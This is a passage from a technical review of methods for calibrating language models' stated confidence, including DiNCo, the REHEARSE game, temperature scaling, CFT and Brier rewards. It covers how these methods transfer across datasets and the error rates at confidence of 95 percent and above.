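Here f(c₀) is the model's confidence in its answer, and f(c) is its confidence in alternative c. A separate language model supplies the weight w(c), which is low if the alternative repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. If a model gives 95 percent to its answer and 60 and 35 percent to two distinct alternatives that contradict it, the total is 190 percent and the normalized confidence is 50 percent. DiNCo averages this figure with the sampled confidence.

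The average combines two signals that often differ. In a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest in only 592 cases.

DiNCo can separate answers at the very top of the scale, which temperature scaling can't do. The same model's original confidence was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct, and 24 percent of the wrong answers passed even the strictest threshold on that measure. DiNCo ranked right answers above wrong ones even among answers whose original confidence was 1. Its ECE was also lower than the best alternative method's, by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. With ten calls to the model, it did better than 100 ordinary samples. This fits the earlier finding that repeating a question adds little evidence about whether the answer is true.

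However, DiNCo can't correct a model that has learned a false fact and rejects all the alternatives, because the total stays at or below 1 and the confidence doesn't change. Few answers will reach 99 percent. When all the samples agree and the model assigns 100 percent confidence to its own answer, its weighted confidence in all the alternatives together must still be no more than about 2 percent. With five samples, a single dissenting answer would limit the final figure to 90 percent.

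*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to give models feedback on their confidence. A model answers 50 questions from TruthfulQA and wins or loses points according to a logarithmic score. At 90 percent confidence it gains 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one, while at 99 percent it gains 60 or loses 187. Claiming 99 percent instead of 90 therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 96 percent. The record of the game then goes into the prompt for later questions, along with an instruction to think step by step.

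With the game, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.130, averaged over four models and three question sets. Most of the improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose from 63.5 to 77.4 percent. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell only from about 95 to 90 percent. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the ECE to 0.166.

The full method lowered the ECE of o3-mini, initially the best calibrated of the four models, only from 0.101 to 0.087, and discrimination got worse. The game also provides little evidence about the top of the scale. It caps confidence at 99 percent, and a model that was right 99 percent of the time would make at least one error in only about two out of five games.

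### Do corrections carry over to new questions?

A correction fitted to one set of questions may be wrong for another, since overconfidence tends to increase with difficulty. The next table compares ECEs on questions that differ from those used to fit the correction.

| Method | Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | Mixed multiple choice | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 |
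| CFT | Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | Mixed multiple choice | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| One temperature | OLMo 2 7B | Mixed multiple choice | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| CFT | OLMo 2 7B | Mixed multiple choice | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Adaptive temperature | Llama 2 7B Chat | General instructions | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.125 |
| Brier reward | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.21 |

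(The "before" figure for the Brier reward is that of the base model.)

ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is an easy test of transfer because it has the same format as the training questions and overlaps with them in subject. Even there, Xiao and colleagues found that a single temperature did at least as well as CFT for two of their four models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives the same four models a harder test by training them on general instructions and testing them on multiple-choice questions.

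The adaptive temperature and the Brier reward were tested on data that differed more from their training data, and both improved calibration. But an ECE of 0.21 is far too high for someone who needs confidence to be accurate to within a percentage point. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other datasets, so good calibration on familiar questions is weak evidence of good calibration on new ones.

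The safest course is to refit the correction for each new kind of question, as Luo and colleagues did by fitting a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

### Measurements at 95 percent and above

Most published evidence for these methods consists of averages over the whole scale and charts with ten-point bins. One of the few error rates at the top of the scale comes from Cacioli, who fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The training targets ranged from 5 percent when none were right to 95 percent when all ten were.

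The first attempt, which followed a preregistered plan, failed. It used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so almost all the targets were high and the model learned to give 95 percent confidence nearly every time. Cacioli then added the questions the model usually got wrong. This time the model gave 95 percent confidence for 498 of 1,000 new trivia questions and 5 percent for almost all the others, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.77.

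After the training, 77.1 percent of the 498 answers given with 95 percent confidence were right. Before the training, nearly all answers were given with at least 95 percent confidence, and 41 to 44 percent of those were wrong. The error rate at the top of the scale therefore fell by almost half, but it was still 23 percent, not the 5 percent implied by the stated confidence. Overall accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and the AUROC on MMLU was only 0.62.

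Luo and colleagues plotted accuracy on MedMCQA above a series of confidence thresholds up to 95 percent. Answers above each threshold were more accurate after DACA than before, and the gain grew with the threshold, largely because fewer answers pass after correction. In a two-way choice with a temperature of 2.5, the answers above 95 percent after correction are exactly those that were above 99.94 percent before. A user could have selected the same answers by applying that stricter threshold to the original probabilities.

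For claims above 99 percent, counting errors directly may be more useful than fitting a curve to the whole scale. Suppose a model reports exactly 100 percent confidence for 3,000 answers to questions typical of its intended use, and 60 of those answers are wrong. The developer can replace 100 percent with 98 percent for that group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 97.4 to 98.4 percent. This works even for confidences of exactly 100 percent, which temperature scaling does not change. But it gives every answer in the group the same confidence, so separating the 60 wrong answers from the 2,940 correct ones would require another signal.
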